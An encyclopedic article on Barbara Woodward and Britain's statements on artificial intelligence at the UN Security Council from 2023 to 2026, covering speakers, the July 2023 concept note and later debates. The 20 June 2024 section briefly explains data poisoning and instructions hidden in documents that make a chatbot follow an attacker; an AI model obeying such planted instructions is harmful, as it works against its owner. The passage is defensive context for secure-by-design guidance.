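# Barbara Woodward and the UK's statements on artificial intelligence at the UN Security Council

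## Who Barbara Woodward is and who speaks for Britain in the Security Council

Dame Barbara Woodward is a British diplomat who served from 2020 to October 2025 as the United Kingdom's Permanent Representative to the United Nations, the ambassador who heads the country's mission in New York. The Security Council, the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security, has 15 members, and Britain is one of the five with permanent seats. The Council held its first formal meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) during Woodward's time there, and Britain spoke at all of them. Other people sometimes spoke for Britain, so a British statement from those meetings can't be attributed to Woodward without checking who delivered it.

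### Career

Woodward took a master's degree in history at St Andrews in 1983, taught English at two Chinese universities from 1986 to 1988, and took a second master's, in international relations, at Yale in 1990. She joined the Foreign Office in 1994 and spent her first four years at the embassy in Moscow. According to the government's biography, *Dame Barbara Woodward GCMG OBE*, she received her OBE for helping to secure the release of two British hostages from Chechnya. She went to Beijing in 2003 and was deputy ambassador there from 2007 to 2009. She then spent two years at the Home Office as international director of the UK Border Agency, and joined the Foreign Office's board in October 2011 as director general for economic and consular affairs.

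In February 2015 she became ambassador to China, the first woman in the post, and stayed until 2020. According to her biography, trade between the two countries doubled to $100 billion in that period. The biography lists her areas of expertise as the economic, commercial and security aspects of foreign policy, which does not include technology. She came to AI as a senior generalist whose job was to represent the British government on everything on the UN's agenda.

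Dominic Raab, then Foreign Secretary, announced her UN appointment in August 2020, as the BBC's *UK names new top diplomat to United Nations* reported. She presented her credentials on 2 December, according to the United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of United Kingdom Pays Courtesy Call on Secretary-General*. Her term ended on 3 October 2025. Since 1 December 2025 she has been Deputy National Security Adviser (International) at the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister.

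A government notice, *Change of UK Ambassador and Permanent Representative to the United Nations*, first named Christian Turner to succeed Woodward at the end of 2025. The Prime Minister then sent Turner to Washington instead. The Daily Pioneer's *British PM appoints new ambassador to US* described him as already holding the UN post, but the government's own pages suggest he had not taken it up. James Kariuki, Woodward's deputy, ran the mission as chargé d'affaires, the title of a diplomat who stands in while the ambassador's post is vacant. By late July 2026 Kate Foster held that title, and she used it when she read a statement on Ukraine, *The United Kingdom remains resolute and unwavering in its commitment to Ukraine*. A second notice, also titled *Change of UK Ambassador and Permanent Representative to the United Nations* (2026), named Dame Sarah MacIntosh, a former ambassador to NATO,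 as Woodward's direct successor. MacIntosh took over on 29 July 2026 and was speaking in the Council as Permanent Representative by 9 November, when she read *Along with our partners we will stand with Ukraine* (2026).

### How a British statement comes about

Ambassadors at the UN act on instructions from their capitals, so Britain's speeches in the Security Council state positions decided by the British government. The way Britain publishes them is consistent with this. The headline gives the message and the label "UK statement at the UN Security Council", with the speaker's name underneath, and the publisher is the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office. Older speeches also carry a banner naming the government of the day. The banner on *Technology is changing how we monitor, understand and respond to conflict*, which the diplomat James Roscoe read at a Council briefing in 2022, names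 the Johnson government of 2019 to 2022.

Four kinds of people deliver the UK's statements. Ministers speak at some of the meetings that a Council presidency bills as high-level. The Permanent Representative delivers many of the other statements. Her deputy can do everything she can do in the chamber. The government's page on the diplomat *Archie Young* describes the Deputy Permanent Representative as a senior diplomat with the rank of ambassador who acts as alternate across the full range of UN business, including the Security Council. At informal meetings, a more junior member of the mission may speak, with the title of UK spokesperson.

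A statement delivered by the deputy therefore commits Britain as much as one delivered by the Permanent Representative or the Foreign Secretary. For the same reason, a speech is poor evidence of the private views of the person who delivers it. When Woodward told the Council that the UK supported something, she was reporting a policy. She may well have shaped some of the wording, and as head of mission she presumably had a say in statements her colleagues delivered, but the transcripts don't show what she contributed.

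### What the presidency can do

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members in English alphabetical order, so a country's turn comes about every fifteen months. Britain held it in July 2023, when Woodward was head of mission, and most recently in February 2026.

Much of the president's work is routine, such as chairing meetings, giving speakers the floor and speaking to the press. Kariuki opened Britain's presidency in February 2026 with a press conference on the programme of work, the Council's calendar for the month. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Work Programme for February*, he promised to speak to the press again before meetings on Syria and Libya. Asked about the UN's possible "financial collapse", he said he did not think that was for the Security Council to discuss.

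The presidency matters more for a new subject like AI because its holder can choose the theme of a signature event, invite ministers and expert briefers, and circulate a concept note, a short paper with questions for the speakers. The United States did this for the meeting of 19 December 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a preview by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. In its concept note, the United States asked how states can ensure responsible development of AI, how they can avoid a patchwork of rules that shuts out poorer countries, and what safeguards military uses need. South Korea chose AI for its signature event in September 2025, and President Lee Jae Myung was due to chair, according to Security Council Report's preview, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

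None of this lets a president decide anything for the other fourteen members. Speakers can ignore a concept note, and a presidential statement needs every member's agreement because the president issues it in the name of the whole Council. On 21 October 2024 the Council adopted one, drafted by Switzerland, on taking scientific advances into account more systematically. Still, getting a subject discussed matters when members disagree about whether it belongs in the Council. Before the December 2024 meeting, Security Council Report expected some members to argue that the Council must keep up with technology to prevent threats, and others to prefer the General Assembly and specialised forums. It also noted Russia's concern about pre-empting existing talks on cyber security and autonomous weapons.

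A president also speaks in two roles, for the Council when running the meeting and for their own country when giving a national statement, and anyone quoting from a meeting can easily confuse the two. On 19 December 2024 Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, chaired the meeting, thanked the briefers as president, and then announced that he would make a statement in his national role. James Cleverly, the British Foreign Secretary, did the same on 18 July 2023. The United Nations summary of that meeting lists him as Council president for July and marks his speech as one in his national capacity. Only that speech is a statement of British policy.

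### Briefings, open debates and Arria-formula meetings

Between 2023 and 2026, the Council discussed AI in three formats, which differ in who may speak and what evidence of the discussion remains.

At a briefing, the Council hears from invited experts or officials, and then its own members respond. On 19 December 2024, according to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), Blinken opened the meeting and invited two computer scientists, Yann LeCun of Meta and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, to take part. He did so under rule 39 of the Council's procedure, which allows it to hear people with relevant knowledge. Secretary-General António Guterres spoke first, followed by LeCun and Li, and then the members, beginning with Blinken. The record's opening page lists one representative for each of the 15 members.

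In an open debate, UN members without a seat on the Council can ask to take part under rule 37, which makes the list of speakers longer. The debate of 24 September 2025 ran for just over three hours. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine-made transcript of the recording, carries a warning that it is not an official record. It is useful for finding a passage but should not be the only source for who said it.

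Arria-formula meetings are named after Diego Arria, a Venezuelan ambassador who began the practice in 1992. They are informal gatherings that adopt no decisions, and a Council member can call one without holding the presidency. The UN produces no verbatim record of them, so the evidence consists largely of what each delegation chooses to publish. This explains why the British list has a gap for the Arria-formula meeting on AI that Greece, France and South Korea organised on 4 April 2025, where the British speaker, if there was one, remains unidentified. The United Arab Emirates, which no longer had a Council seat, published the statement that its ambassador, Mohamed Abushahab, read there.

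### Britain's statements, by speaker

Government transcripts show who spoke for the UK on most of the other occasions. Mungo Woodifield, the UK spokesperson, read *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI* on 19 December 2023, at an Arria-formula meeting on AI and disinformation convened by the United Arab Emirates and Albania. Woodward read *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves* at the October 2024 meeting on scientific developments. She had also spoken in an open debate on cyber security on 20 June 2024. *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, includes that debate in its account of the Council and AI. The sources for September 2025 are the transcript of *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, which David Lammy read as Deputy Prime Minister, and the United Nations' official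 summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

It is less certain who spoke for Britain on the latest occasion, the Council's open debate on 24 November 2026 about resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) covered Guterres's speech, most of it about AI, and Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) followed the day's discussion of AI and drones. The British mission's page, *UK Mission to the United Nations (New York)*, lists a Council statement whose title begins "Technology will not make peace for us". The title fits that debate well, but the listing has neither a date nor a speaker. The speaker cannot be assumed to be MacIntosh, because a junior Foreign Office minister, Chris Elmore, spoke for Britain at a debate on new technology at sea on 29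 October 2026, as Newsroom America's *UK Sets Out Three Priorities for Emerging Technologies in Maritime Security* (2026) reported.

| Date | Occasion | Speaker for the UK | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | First formal Council meeting on AI, under the UK presidency | James Cleverly, Foreign Secretary | United Nations summary |
| 19 December 2023 | Arria-formula meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation | Mungo Woodifield, UK spokesperson | *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI* |
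| 20 June 2024 | Open debate on cyber security | Barbara Woodward, Permanent Representative | Stimson Center, for the debate |
| 21 October 2024 | Meeting on scientific developments and security | Barbara Woodward, Permanent Representative | *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves* |
| 19 December 2024 | Briefing on AI, under the US presidency | James Kariuki, Deputy Permanent Representative | UN Security Council verbatim record; transcript of Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security* |
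| 4 April 2025 | Arria-formula meeting on AI | Not identified | Abushahab, for the meeting |
| 24 September 2025 | Open debate on AI, under the South Korean presidency | David Lammy, Deputy Prime Minister | Lammy; United Nations summary |
| 24 November 2026 | Open debate on conflict resolution and technological change | Not identified | Xinhua and *UK Mission to the United Nations (New York)* |

Woodward is listed for two dates, and AI was not the title subject of the meeting on either. The Council held three formal meetings on AI while she was Permanent Representative. The Foreign Secretary gave the British national statement at one, Woodward's deputy at another and the Deputy Prime Minister at the third. Woodward also chaired the Council in July 2023, but a president's remarks are not a national statement.

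The table omits the maritime debate, where AI was at most in the background, and two earlier British statements on technology, Kariuki's *Effective use of technology to improve peacekeeping*, from a 2021 briefing, and Roscoe's of 2022. It also omits a Council briefing of 2 March 2026 on children, technology and education in conflict, which appears in Security Council Report's *What's In Blue*. Including these would not add an entry for Woodward, because she read neither of the early statements and had left New York before the 2026 meetings.

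### The speaker on 19 December 2024

James Kariuki delivered the British statement of 19 December 2024, though some accounts credit it to Woodward. The verbatim record, S/PV.9821, lists "Mr. Kariuki" as the United Kingdom's representative, and the government's transcript introduces the text as a statement by "Ambassador James Kariuki, UK Deputy Permanent Representative to the UN". The Security Council's record was provisional, so delegations could still correct their speeches, but that is no reason to doubt the name, since the British government published the same one on the day of the meeting.

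Kariuki's speech is easy to misattribute to Woodward, who headed the mission at the time and had spoken in the Council on a related subject two months earlier. Kariuki also held the rank of ambassador, so a reader who saw "the UK ambassador" in a news report could easily have assumed it meant Woodward. Quotations from the speech belong under Kariuki's name, as does its announcement that Britain was writing a paper on the uses of AI in peacekeeping.

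## What Woodward said and did as Council president in July 2023

Woodward opened Britain's presidency with a press conference on 3 July 2023. The press conference is the fullest source for her own remarks on AI that summer.

### The press conference of 3 July

Woodward talked that day about Ukraine, sexual violence in conflict, aid to Syria and the case for enlarging the Council, but she gave AI the most prominence. In UNifeed's *UN / UK Presser* (2023), a clip from the UN's video news service, she announces that Britain will bring AI "to the Security Council for the very first time" with its signature event of the month.

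According to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July*, Woodward said that humanity "stands on the precipice of this gigantic technological leap forward". She said Britain wanted a multilateral approach to the opportunities and risks because no country could manage them alone. VOA's *UN to Hold First Meeting on Potential AI Threats to Global Peace* reported that she thought AI could improve humanitarian aid and UN development programmes, assist peacekeepers, and support conflict prevention by collecting and analysing data. She thought it might also narrow the gap between developing and developed countries.

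When a reporter asked Woodward to say more about the meeting, she named two dangers. According to the UN's account, she said it was not difficult to imagine what would happen if autonomous weapons went unregulated, or if someone put AI in control of nuclear weapons. *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN*, an article from PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, gives the second danger as "the unregulated use of nuclear weapons", which need not involve AI. The UN's version is the better one to rely on because VOA also reports that she spoke of AI in control of nuclear weapons. All three sources paraphrase her, so none of their wording should be quoted as hers.

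Bernama's *UN Security Council to debate AI on July 18, says UK envoy* (2023), a Malaysian news agency's report based on Turkey's Anadolu Agency, includes a remark that the others leave out. Woodward said she was bringing the subject to the Council because AI is not itself an actor, and humans deploy it, direct it and can see its risks. She seems to have meant that the Council deals with the conduct of governments and armed groups, so their use of AI is part of its normal work. This is a sensible argument for holding the meeting, but it covers only the risks of people misusing AI, and not the risk of people losing control of it, which several speakers raised on 18 July.

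Probably little of this was Woodward's own thinking. On 27 June, six days before the press conference, her deputy James Kariuki had told PassBlue that Britain wanted a serious discussion of AI's opportunities and risks, and of how "inclusive international cooperation" could promote its "safe and responsible use". The concept note that Woodward sent out in mid-July uses much the same phrases. The mission evidently had an agreed line before she met the press. She also tied the meeting to the AI summit that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced for later in the year, and Security Council Report likewise saw the meeting as part of a wider British campaign. The nuclear and autonomous weapons examples are the part of her remarks most likely to have been her own choice, because she gave them in answer to a question and the concept note mentions neither.

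Woodward set modest aims for the meeting, telling reporters that it would let the Council listen to experts on a new and fast-moving technology and start a discussion among its 15 members. On 6 July she took questions from civil society groups at an online event organised by WFUNA, the federation of UN associations. WFUNA's account, *Civil Society Dialogue with Ambassador Dame Barbara Woodward* (2023), lists AI's potential and its harms among the priorities she set out.

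### The concept note

On 14 July Woodward signed a letter to the Secretary-General with Britain's concept note attached, and the UN circulated both as document S/2023/528. In *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, Woodward (2023) describes the note as one that "the United Kingdom has prepared", so it is a government paper issued under her signature.

The British note first describes the change that had brought AI to diplomats' attention, from systems that carried out specific tasks to the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, which can handle a wide range of tasks and work with images and speech as well as text. Most of the opportunities it lists are tools for work the UN already does. AI might monitor a ceasefire in real time and flag breaches, make mine clearance more accurate, or let a mediator consult a large group of people at once in their own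 dialects. The UN's refugee agency was already using predictive analytics to forecast where conflict would displace people, in a programme called Project Jetson. The note also lists checking compliance with sanctions and spotting the spread of dangerous weapons. It includes uses less directly related to security, such as drug discovery, weather prediction, tackling financial fraud and personalised teaching, on the grounds that development makes the world more stable.

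The note begins with the largest risk, saying that many leading experts had warned that more general AI technologies, "as yet undeveloped", could endanger humanity. Britain neither endorsed nor disputed this warning. The note then lists examples of "AI frontier risks", meaning risks from new capabilities that the latest advances had made possible. These are the overlap of AI with biosecurity, the misuse of advanced systems for cyberattacks, disinformation and its effect on democracy, and the design of weapons of mass destruction.

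The document covered disinformation in the most detail. Realistic fake images, video and audio could spread fear during a conflict, interfere with an election or turn people against UN missions. The document cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers said that false information severely affected their work and threatened their safety. It also warned that attackers could hijack unsecured AI systems to shut them down or manipulate them. To prevent this, it recommended making safety and security a priority when systems are designed, an approach known as "secure by design".

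The note does not mention autonomous weapons or AI in control of nuclear weapons, the two dangers Woodward had named eleven days earlier. It does state generally that widespread military use of AI will change the nature of armed conflict. Britain gave no reason for leaving the two dangers out. This is a guess, but it may have avoided autonomous weapons because governments were already discussing that contentious subject in Geneva, and it wanted to draw the fourteen other Council members into a first conversation.

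Britain asked for little from the Council itself. In the note's account of their role, members could promote useful applications of AI, give experts a platform, affirm the importance of international cooperation, and take account of AI when they wrote mandates and resolutions. There is no proposal for a new body or for rules that the Council would impose. PassBlue's headline about "global oversight" therefore goes beyond anything in the British text. The note ends with three guiding questions for speakers:

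1. How can Council members promote the safe and responsible development of AI while seizing its opportunities for sustainable development?
2. How can AI improve the UN's tools for peace and security, and what protection might peace operations need from its effects?
3. How can the Council better monitor and prevent the risk that AI makes conflict and instability worse?

Only the third question treats AI as a threat for the Council to deal with, and even that question uses the verbs "monitor and prevent".

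### The meeting of 18 July

At the start of July, Security Council Report expected the experts at the meeting to be Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee. By the time Woodward signed her letter, the experts were Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yi Zeng was also co-director of a China-UK centre for AI ethics, which the UK government mentioned in its press release for the day, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation*.

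The verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) shows that the Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, opened the meeting at 10.05 a.m. and Secretary-General António Guterres spoke first. Guterres said AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already available to the public, the tools could cross borders almost without trace, and private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. He welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one of its models. He also addressed two dangers missing from Britain's note, calling for a binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control and for agreement that humans must never give up control of nuclear weapons.

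Clark argued that governments could not leave the development of AI to a small number of competing companies. He warned that people could misuse the systems, since a model that helps with biology might also help to make a biological weapon, and that the systems were unpredictable because nobody fully understood them. He compared developing them to building engines without understanding combustion. He proposed testing as the remedy, but said there were no agreed standards for evaluating the most advanced systems, and that without them governments could not hold the companies to account.

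Yi Zeng, who said he was giving a personal view, told members that existing AI processed information without understanding it, so people should not let it make life-and-death decisions or conduct negotiations between countries. He thought both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. He also suggested that the Council consider setting up a working group on AI for peace and security, which was the day's most specific suggestion for the Council itself. He argued that experts could meet there more flexibly than ambassadors and agree more easily on the science before advising members.

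Cleverly then gave the British statement. He justified the meeting in one line, "AI will affect the work of the Council", and supported it with examples. AI could strengthen or upset strategic stability, it was already changing the speed and spread of disinformation, and it could help states or armed groups to acquire weapons of mass destruction, though it could also help to stop them. The British vision, he said, rested on four "irreducible principles". The government's own transcript, Cleverly, in *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, sets them out in almost the same words as the UN record:

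| Principle | What Cleverly said it required of AI |
|---|---|
| Open | Support for freedom and democracy |
| Responsible | Consistency with the rule of law and human rights |
| Secure | Safety and predictability by design, with protection for property rights, privacy and national security |
| Resilient | Public trust, and protection for critical systems |

These four principles differ from the five that PassBlue summarised, which came from Britain's March white paper on AI regulation and were meant for domestic regulators. Three of the four are broad enough that most governments could accept them. The exception is "open", which Cleverly defined by reference to democracy. He did not say how to check whether a system met the principles, and he did not ask the Council for a decision. He pointed instead to work in other bodies, including UNESCO, the G7 and the G20, and to the summit Britain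 planned for the autumn.

Woodward shared the chair with Cleverly. The cover of the meeting record lists the president as "Mr. Cleverly/Dame Barbara Woodward", but the text inside uses "The President" for whoever is presiding and doesn't mark the handover. The way speakers addressed the chair shows roughly when it happened. The United Arab Emirates, the fourth member to speak, thanked "Mr. President", and China, which spoke next, welcomed "His Excellency". Albania, the fourteenth, thanked "Madam President", so Woodward had taken over by then. She was presumably still presiding when Russia spoke last and when the president thanked the experts and closed the meeting at 12.15 p.m. She gave no national statement, and those brief closing remarks are the only words in the record that may be hers.

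The record is also a safer source than the UN's press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Mozambique's minister said that states should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. The summary misreports this as Mozambique citing "credible evidence" that AI poses a real risk.

### Whether AI belonged in the Council

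Security Council Report had predicted that members would disagree about whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI, and they did. Russia made the most sweeping objection. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said the choice of the Council chamber was "not obvious to us", and that the British concept note merely listed technological trends that could apply to any subject. He said the risks needed years of professional discussion, which specialised forums had already begun, and that duplicating their work would be counterproductive. He also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI.

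Polyanskiy had a point about the note, since its passages on drug discovery and teaching have only a loose connection with the Council's work. His main claim, that the attempt to link AI with threats to international peace and security was "somewhat artificial", was weaker. He said he had asked an AI system whether AI posed such a threat, read out its reply, and said that AI agreed with him. But the reply was closer to the British position, since it listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible threats, along with a possible positive impact. Guterres had also given the Council a concrete link when he reported that AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting peacekeeping and humanitarian operations.

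Brazil's objection was more careful. Its ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, accepted that AI would have military uses and that the Council should be ready to respond to incidents. But he thought it premature to view AI mainly as a security matter, since companies had developed it mostly for civilian purposes. He said the Council would "overly securitize the topic" if it took over the discussion. He wanted the long-term debate to take place in the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat. Ghana agreed that drawing up principles should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because the wider membership had an equal stake in the result.

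China's complaint was less about the Council. Zhang Jun accused certain developed countries of building "exclusive small clubs" and of obstructing other countries' technological progress. He named no countries, but several of the initiatives Cleverly had just praised, including the G7's, had limited membership. Zhang also said the Council could carry out in-depth studies of AI in conflict, which suggests China did not want to keep the subject out of the Council. He claimed some credit for bringing it there. China had hosted an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies, including AI, in 2021, so Britain's meeting was the first only among formal meetings devoted to AI.

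Other members argued for a Council role. Switzerland said the Council had a responsibility to monitor AI for threats to peace, guided by whatever legal framework the General Assembly produced. Malta spoke of an "anticipatory role", and the United States pointed out that the Council already had experience with technologies with both civilian and military uses.

These positions were closer than the speeches made them sound. Brazil and Ghana did not want fifteen countries writing rules for everyone, and Britain had not proposed that. Having the Council watch for dangers while the General Assembly worked on principles would have satisfied Switzerland and answered most of what Brazil said. Only Russia denied that the Council had good reason to hold the discussion at all. Its argument depended on there being no real link between AI and security, "at least not yet", as Polyanskiy put it, so it would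 fail once such a link emerged. Brazil's concern was more lasting, because if AI became an established Council subject, five countries would have a veto over the Council's decisions on it.

### UNA-UK's complaint about autonomous weapons

The sharpest British criticism came from the United Nations Association of the UK (UNA-UK), a charity that campaigns on UN affairs and wanted a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons. The charity recalled in *UN Security Council holds first ever debate on AI, peace and security* (2023) that earlier in July Woodward had told one of its staff, Ben Donaldson, that "the two big areas of concern" would be "autonomous weapons and nuclear". But Cleverly touched only briefly on accountability for decisions in battle and did not mention autonomous weapons.

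Cleverly's only sentence on the use of AI in combat was that it "poses moral questions about accountability for lethal decisions on the battlefield". He did a little better on nuclear weapons, mentioning "strategic stability" and "deterrence", terms that diplomats use mainly about those weapons, but he said nothing about keeping AI out of the decision to launch them.

The complaint applies to the British statement but would be unfair to the meeting as a whole. Guterres and Yi Zeng both called for human control of such weapons, and ten of the other fourteen members brought up autonomous weapons or killing by autonomous machines, some of them only in passing. Ecuador and Malta wanted bans. Woodward was largely right if she meant that the Council would look at these subjects, but wrong if she meant that Britain would press them. She gave Donaldson the same two examples she gave on 3 July, which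 makes it less likely that she improvised them that day. She may have expected the British statement to include more about weapons than the version Cleverly delivered, but there is no public evidence of how the text changed or who changed it.

### What the meeting produced

The Council adopted nothing on AI in July 2023. Security Council Report had said beforehand that no outcome was expected, and the UN staff newsletter *UN Security Council in Review* (2023), which covers the Council's work that month, confirms that there was none. Members passed three resolutions, on Yemen, Haiti and the Central African Republic. They issued no presidential statement, and their five press statements dealt with other matters.

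The meeting made AI a subject that later Council presidents could take up, and the United States and South Korea both did. Five months later, in *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI*, the British diplomat Mungo Woodifield welcomed a further discussion of disinformation and recalled that it had been a common concern at the July meeting. ChatGPT was getting so much attention that other governments might well have brought AI to the Council without Britain, so the British presidency probably deserves more credit for the timing than for introducing the subject.

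The Council does not seem to have acted on Yi Zeng's proposal for a working group. He repeated it in his published text, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), but none of the fifteen members took it up in the meeting, and Cleverly, who spoke straight after him, didn't mention it. China came closest, by suggesting in-depth studies. Security Council Report's September 2025 review of the Council's work on AI includes no such group. The closest idea in the review came from an unnamed member at the April 2025 Arria-formula meeting, who noted that some Council committees already review the threats from new technologies from time to time and thought the whole Council could do the same.

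On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, joined only by France, Denmark and Greece, issued a statement promising to "remain seized" of what AI meant for the Council's mandate. Britain did not sign it. The Stimson Center took the statement's cautious wording as a sign that UN members still disagreed about whether the Council should have any part in governing AI.

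## The UK's Council statements touching on AI in 2024

Woodward chaired part of the Council's first meeting on AI but gave no British statement there. In 2024 she gave two statements that touched on AI, on 20 June and 21 October, and her deputy, James Kariuki, gave a third on 19 December. All three were short, and only Kariuki's was mainly about AI.

### 20 June: AI systems as targets

At the open debate on cyber security on 20 June, Woodward delivered *Cyber threats will present an ever greater number of risks*, which identified three trends that mattered to Britain: ransomware, AI, and the growing market in hacking tools. She spent four sentences on AI, and her main point was that malicious actors can exploit weaknesses in an AI system to "induce specific behaviour or manipulate its decision-making".

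An attacker can do this in several ways, such as corrupting the data a system learns from, which is called data poisoning, or hiding instructions in a document that a chatbot will later read, so that it follows the attacker's wishes instead of its owner's. The following year, the UK government described the military risk in *United Kingdom perspectives on the opportunities and challenges to international peace*, a submission to the UN on military AI. It warned that hostile actors could poison data sources or tamper with hardware in the supply chain, and so skew a country's decisions in a crisis.

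As a remedy, Woodward said that AI systems must be "secure by design", and she cited the "Guidelines for Secure AI System Development" as Britain's contribution. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart published these in November 2023, with the backing of agencies in other countries. The guidelines are advice for organisations that build AI systems, and they cover four stages of a system's life. When designing a system, developers should work out how someone might attack it. While building it, they should check where their data, models and software come from. Before releasing it, they should test its security and protect the model from theft and tampering. Once it is running, they should watch for odd behaviour and install updates safely.

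Woodward said that keeping the peace "will require" AI systems to be secure by design. That is a strong claim to base on voluntary guidelines, and she didn't ask the Council to take any action on it.

She also said Britain had held the Council's first debate on AI because of this need for security. This explanation was made in hindsight and tailored to a cyber security audience. Secure design had been only one passage in Britain's July 2023 concept note, and most speakers at the debate were worried about other things. When Woodward discussed disinformation later in the June speech, she talked about Russia and did not mention AI.

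### 21 October: AI among other technologies

Four months later the Council met to discuss scientific developments and security. In *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves*, Woodward grouped AI with neurotechnology (devices that read or alter activity in the nervous system) and engineering biology (the design of living things for a purpose). She said these advances offered a great deal but also created risks to peace, particularly where they meet, "causing a compounding effect".

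The idea is that one technology can remove an obstacle that limited another. For instance, AI that predicts how proteins behave might reduce the trial and error in making a dangerous pathogen. Woodward's own examples each involved a single technology. She said that quantum computers might one day break the encryption that protects humanitarian operations, and that exoskeletons might allow quicker decisions on the battlefield. An exoskeleton is a powered frame that makes its wearer stronger, so it is unclear how it would speed up decisions.

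Woodward was much more definite about disinformation, saying that states and armed groups were using AI "today" to spread it at scale. She named no culprit and gave no figures. Two months later, Yann LeCun of Meta contradicted her at the Council's December briefing, saying that predictions of a flood of AI-made disinformation had "clearly been overblown". The best evidence for Woodward's view came at the Arria-formula meeting of April 2025. According to the United Nations transcript, the UN official Charlotte Scaddan reported that people had used AI-generated images, audio and video as weapons in conflicts from Ukraine to Gaza to Sudan. This supports Woodward's claim that the harm had begun, but its scale, which was the subject of LeCun's objection, is harder to determine.

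Her second theme was dual use, the problem that the same technology serves civilian and military ends. She thought the Council had a role in promoting national, regional and international rules that reduce the security risks without stifling economic growth. She said researchers and users must respect international law, including human rights and humanitarian law. But she did not propose a treaty or say which body should write the rules.

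Woodward's third point was that the Council could act earlier if it used better data, and she named two projects that Britain had supported. One was the African Union's early-warning mechanism. It has a situation room at the union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, linked to monitoring units that Africa's regional organisations run. Analysts there look for signs of coming conflict and advise the union's Peace and Security Council, which is roughly the African counterpart of the UN body. The other was the UN's Complex Risk Analytics Fund, which pools donors' money to pay for crisis data and forecasts that many organisations can share.

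Neither is primarily an AI project, and Woodward described the work as data analytics. She didn't say how much Britain had given or whether either project had predicted a particular conflict. Governments can also ignore warnings, and a veto in the Security Council can block a response however good the forecast was.

Still, the October speech contains the most practical request in the three texts, one that would need no new institution. Woodward endorsed the briefers' recommendation that the Council work more closely with scientists and include scientific analysis in the reports and briefings it already receives on particular countries and conflicts.

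### 19 December: Kariuki on opportunities

Antony Blinken chaired the December briefing, which was entirely about AI. Kariuki covered the dangers to peace in one sentence, saying that AI brought risks that "could escalate conflicts and cause harm", and then moved to its benefits. He said "opportunity" or "opportunities" eight times and "risks" three times.

He said AI could serve peace and security by improving decisions, early warning and emergency planning. He said it could also help peacekeeping missions collect and analyse data and understand what was happening around them, and announced that Britain was writing a paper on this at the request of the UN's Department of Peace Operations. On human rights, he said AI could make information easier to access and help diagnose illness earlier. He cited several resolutions and declarations and a new European convention as signs of progress.

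The only sum of money mentioned in the speech was £58 million, which Britain had given through a programme called AI for Development. In the government's transcript, the money funds "research labs" in six African countries, with more planned for 2025. The UN Security Council's verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), has only "research". Kariuki presented the spending as a way to narrow the gap between countries with and without good access to digital technology. That is a reasonable aim, and several developing countries raised it that morning, but he did not explain how the labs would make anyone safer.

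Kariuki also noted with some pride that two Nobel Prizes had gone to British AI scientists. He gave no names but must have meant Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis. He did not mention that both had signed a public statement in May 2023 ranking the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

### The other speakers in December

Guterres, who had opened the briefing, was much more pessimistic. He said militaries had reportedly already used algorithms in life-and-death decisions, and that AI was eroding human control over the use of force. He called the combination of AI with nuclear weapons "particularly alarming". He asked for new prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026, the same deadline he had given the Council in July 2023. Kariuki praised the Secretary-General's "consistent campaign" on AI, but did not respond to this request, the most specific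 part of that campaign.

LeCun's briefing was closer to Kariuki's tone. He told the Council there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk", or even much more danger than search engines and textbooks. He was talking about the systems of December 2024, which he said could not really reason or plan. Models have since moved well past that description, so the remark should be cited as one prominent scientist's view in 2024. LeCun expected machines to match and then surpass human intellect, probably within a decade or two, though he thought they would remain under human control. He also asked governments not to hinder open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. He had an interest in this, because Meta was a leading producer of them.

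Fei-Fei Li placed more emphasis on public funding. She said a few large corporations and a few countries dominated AI because training the systems takes so much computing power and data, and she urged governments to invest in research as well as regulate. Her main proposal was an international research institute, a network of centres that would share resources and set standards for responsible development. The United Nations' automatic transcript has her calling it MAIRI, but the official record omits the acronym. She also wanted a worldwide research programme to find out how large the risks were, since nobody yet knew. Britain's spending in Africa was a small example of the public investment Li wanted. Kariuki thanked her for an insightful briefing but didn't say whether Britain supported the institute.

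The United States went furthest of the governments when Blinken said that members should use their collective power "to help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". Britain has done the most to promote the subject at the Council, but neither Woodward nor Kariuki suggested in 2024 that the Council should enforce anything. Blinken also condemned the malicious use of AI by any government or group and called on the other members to do the same.

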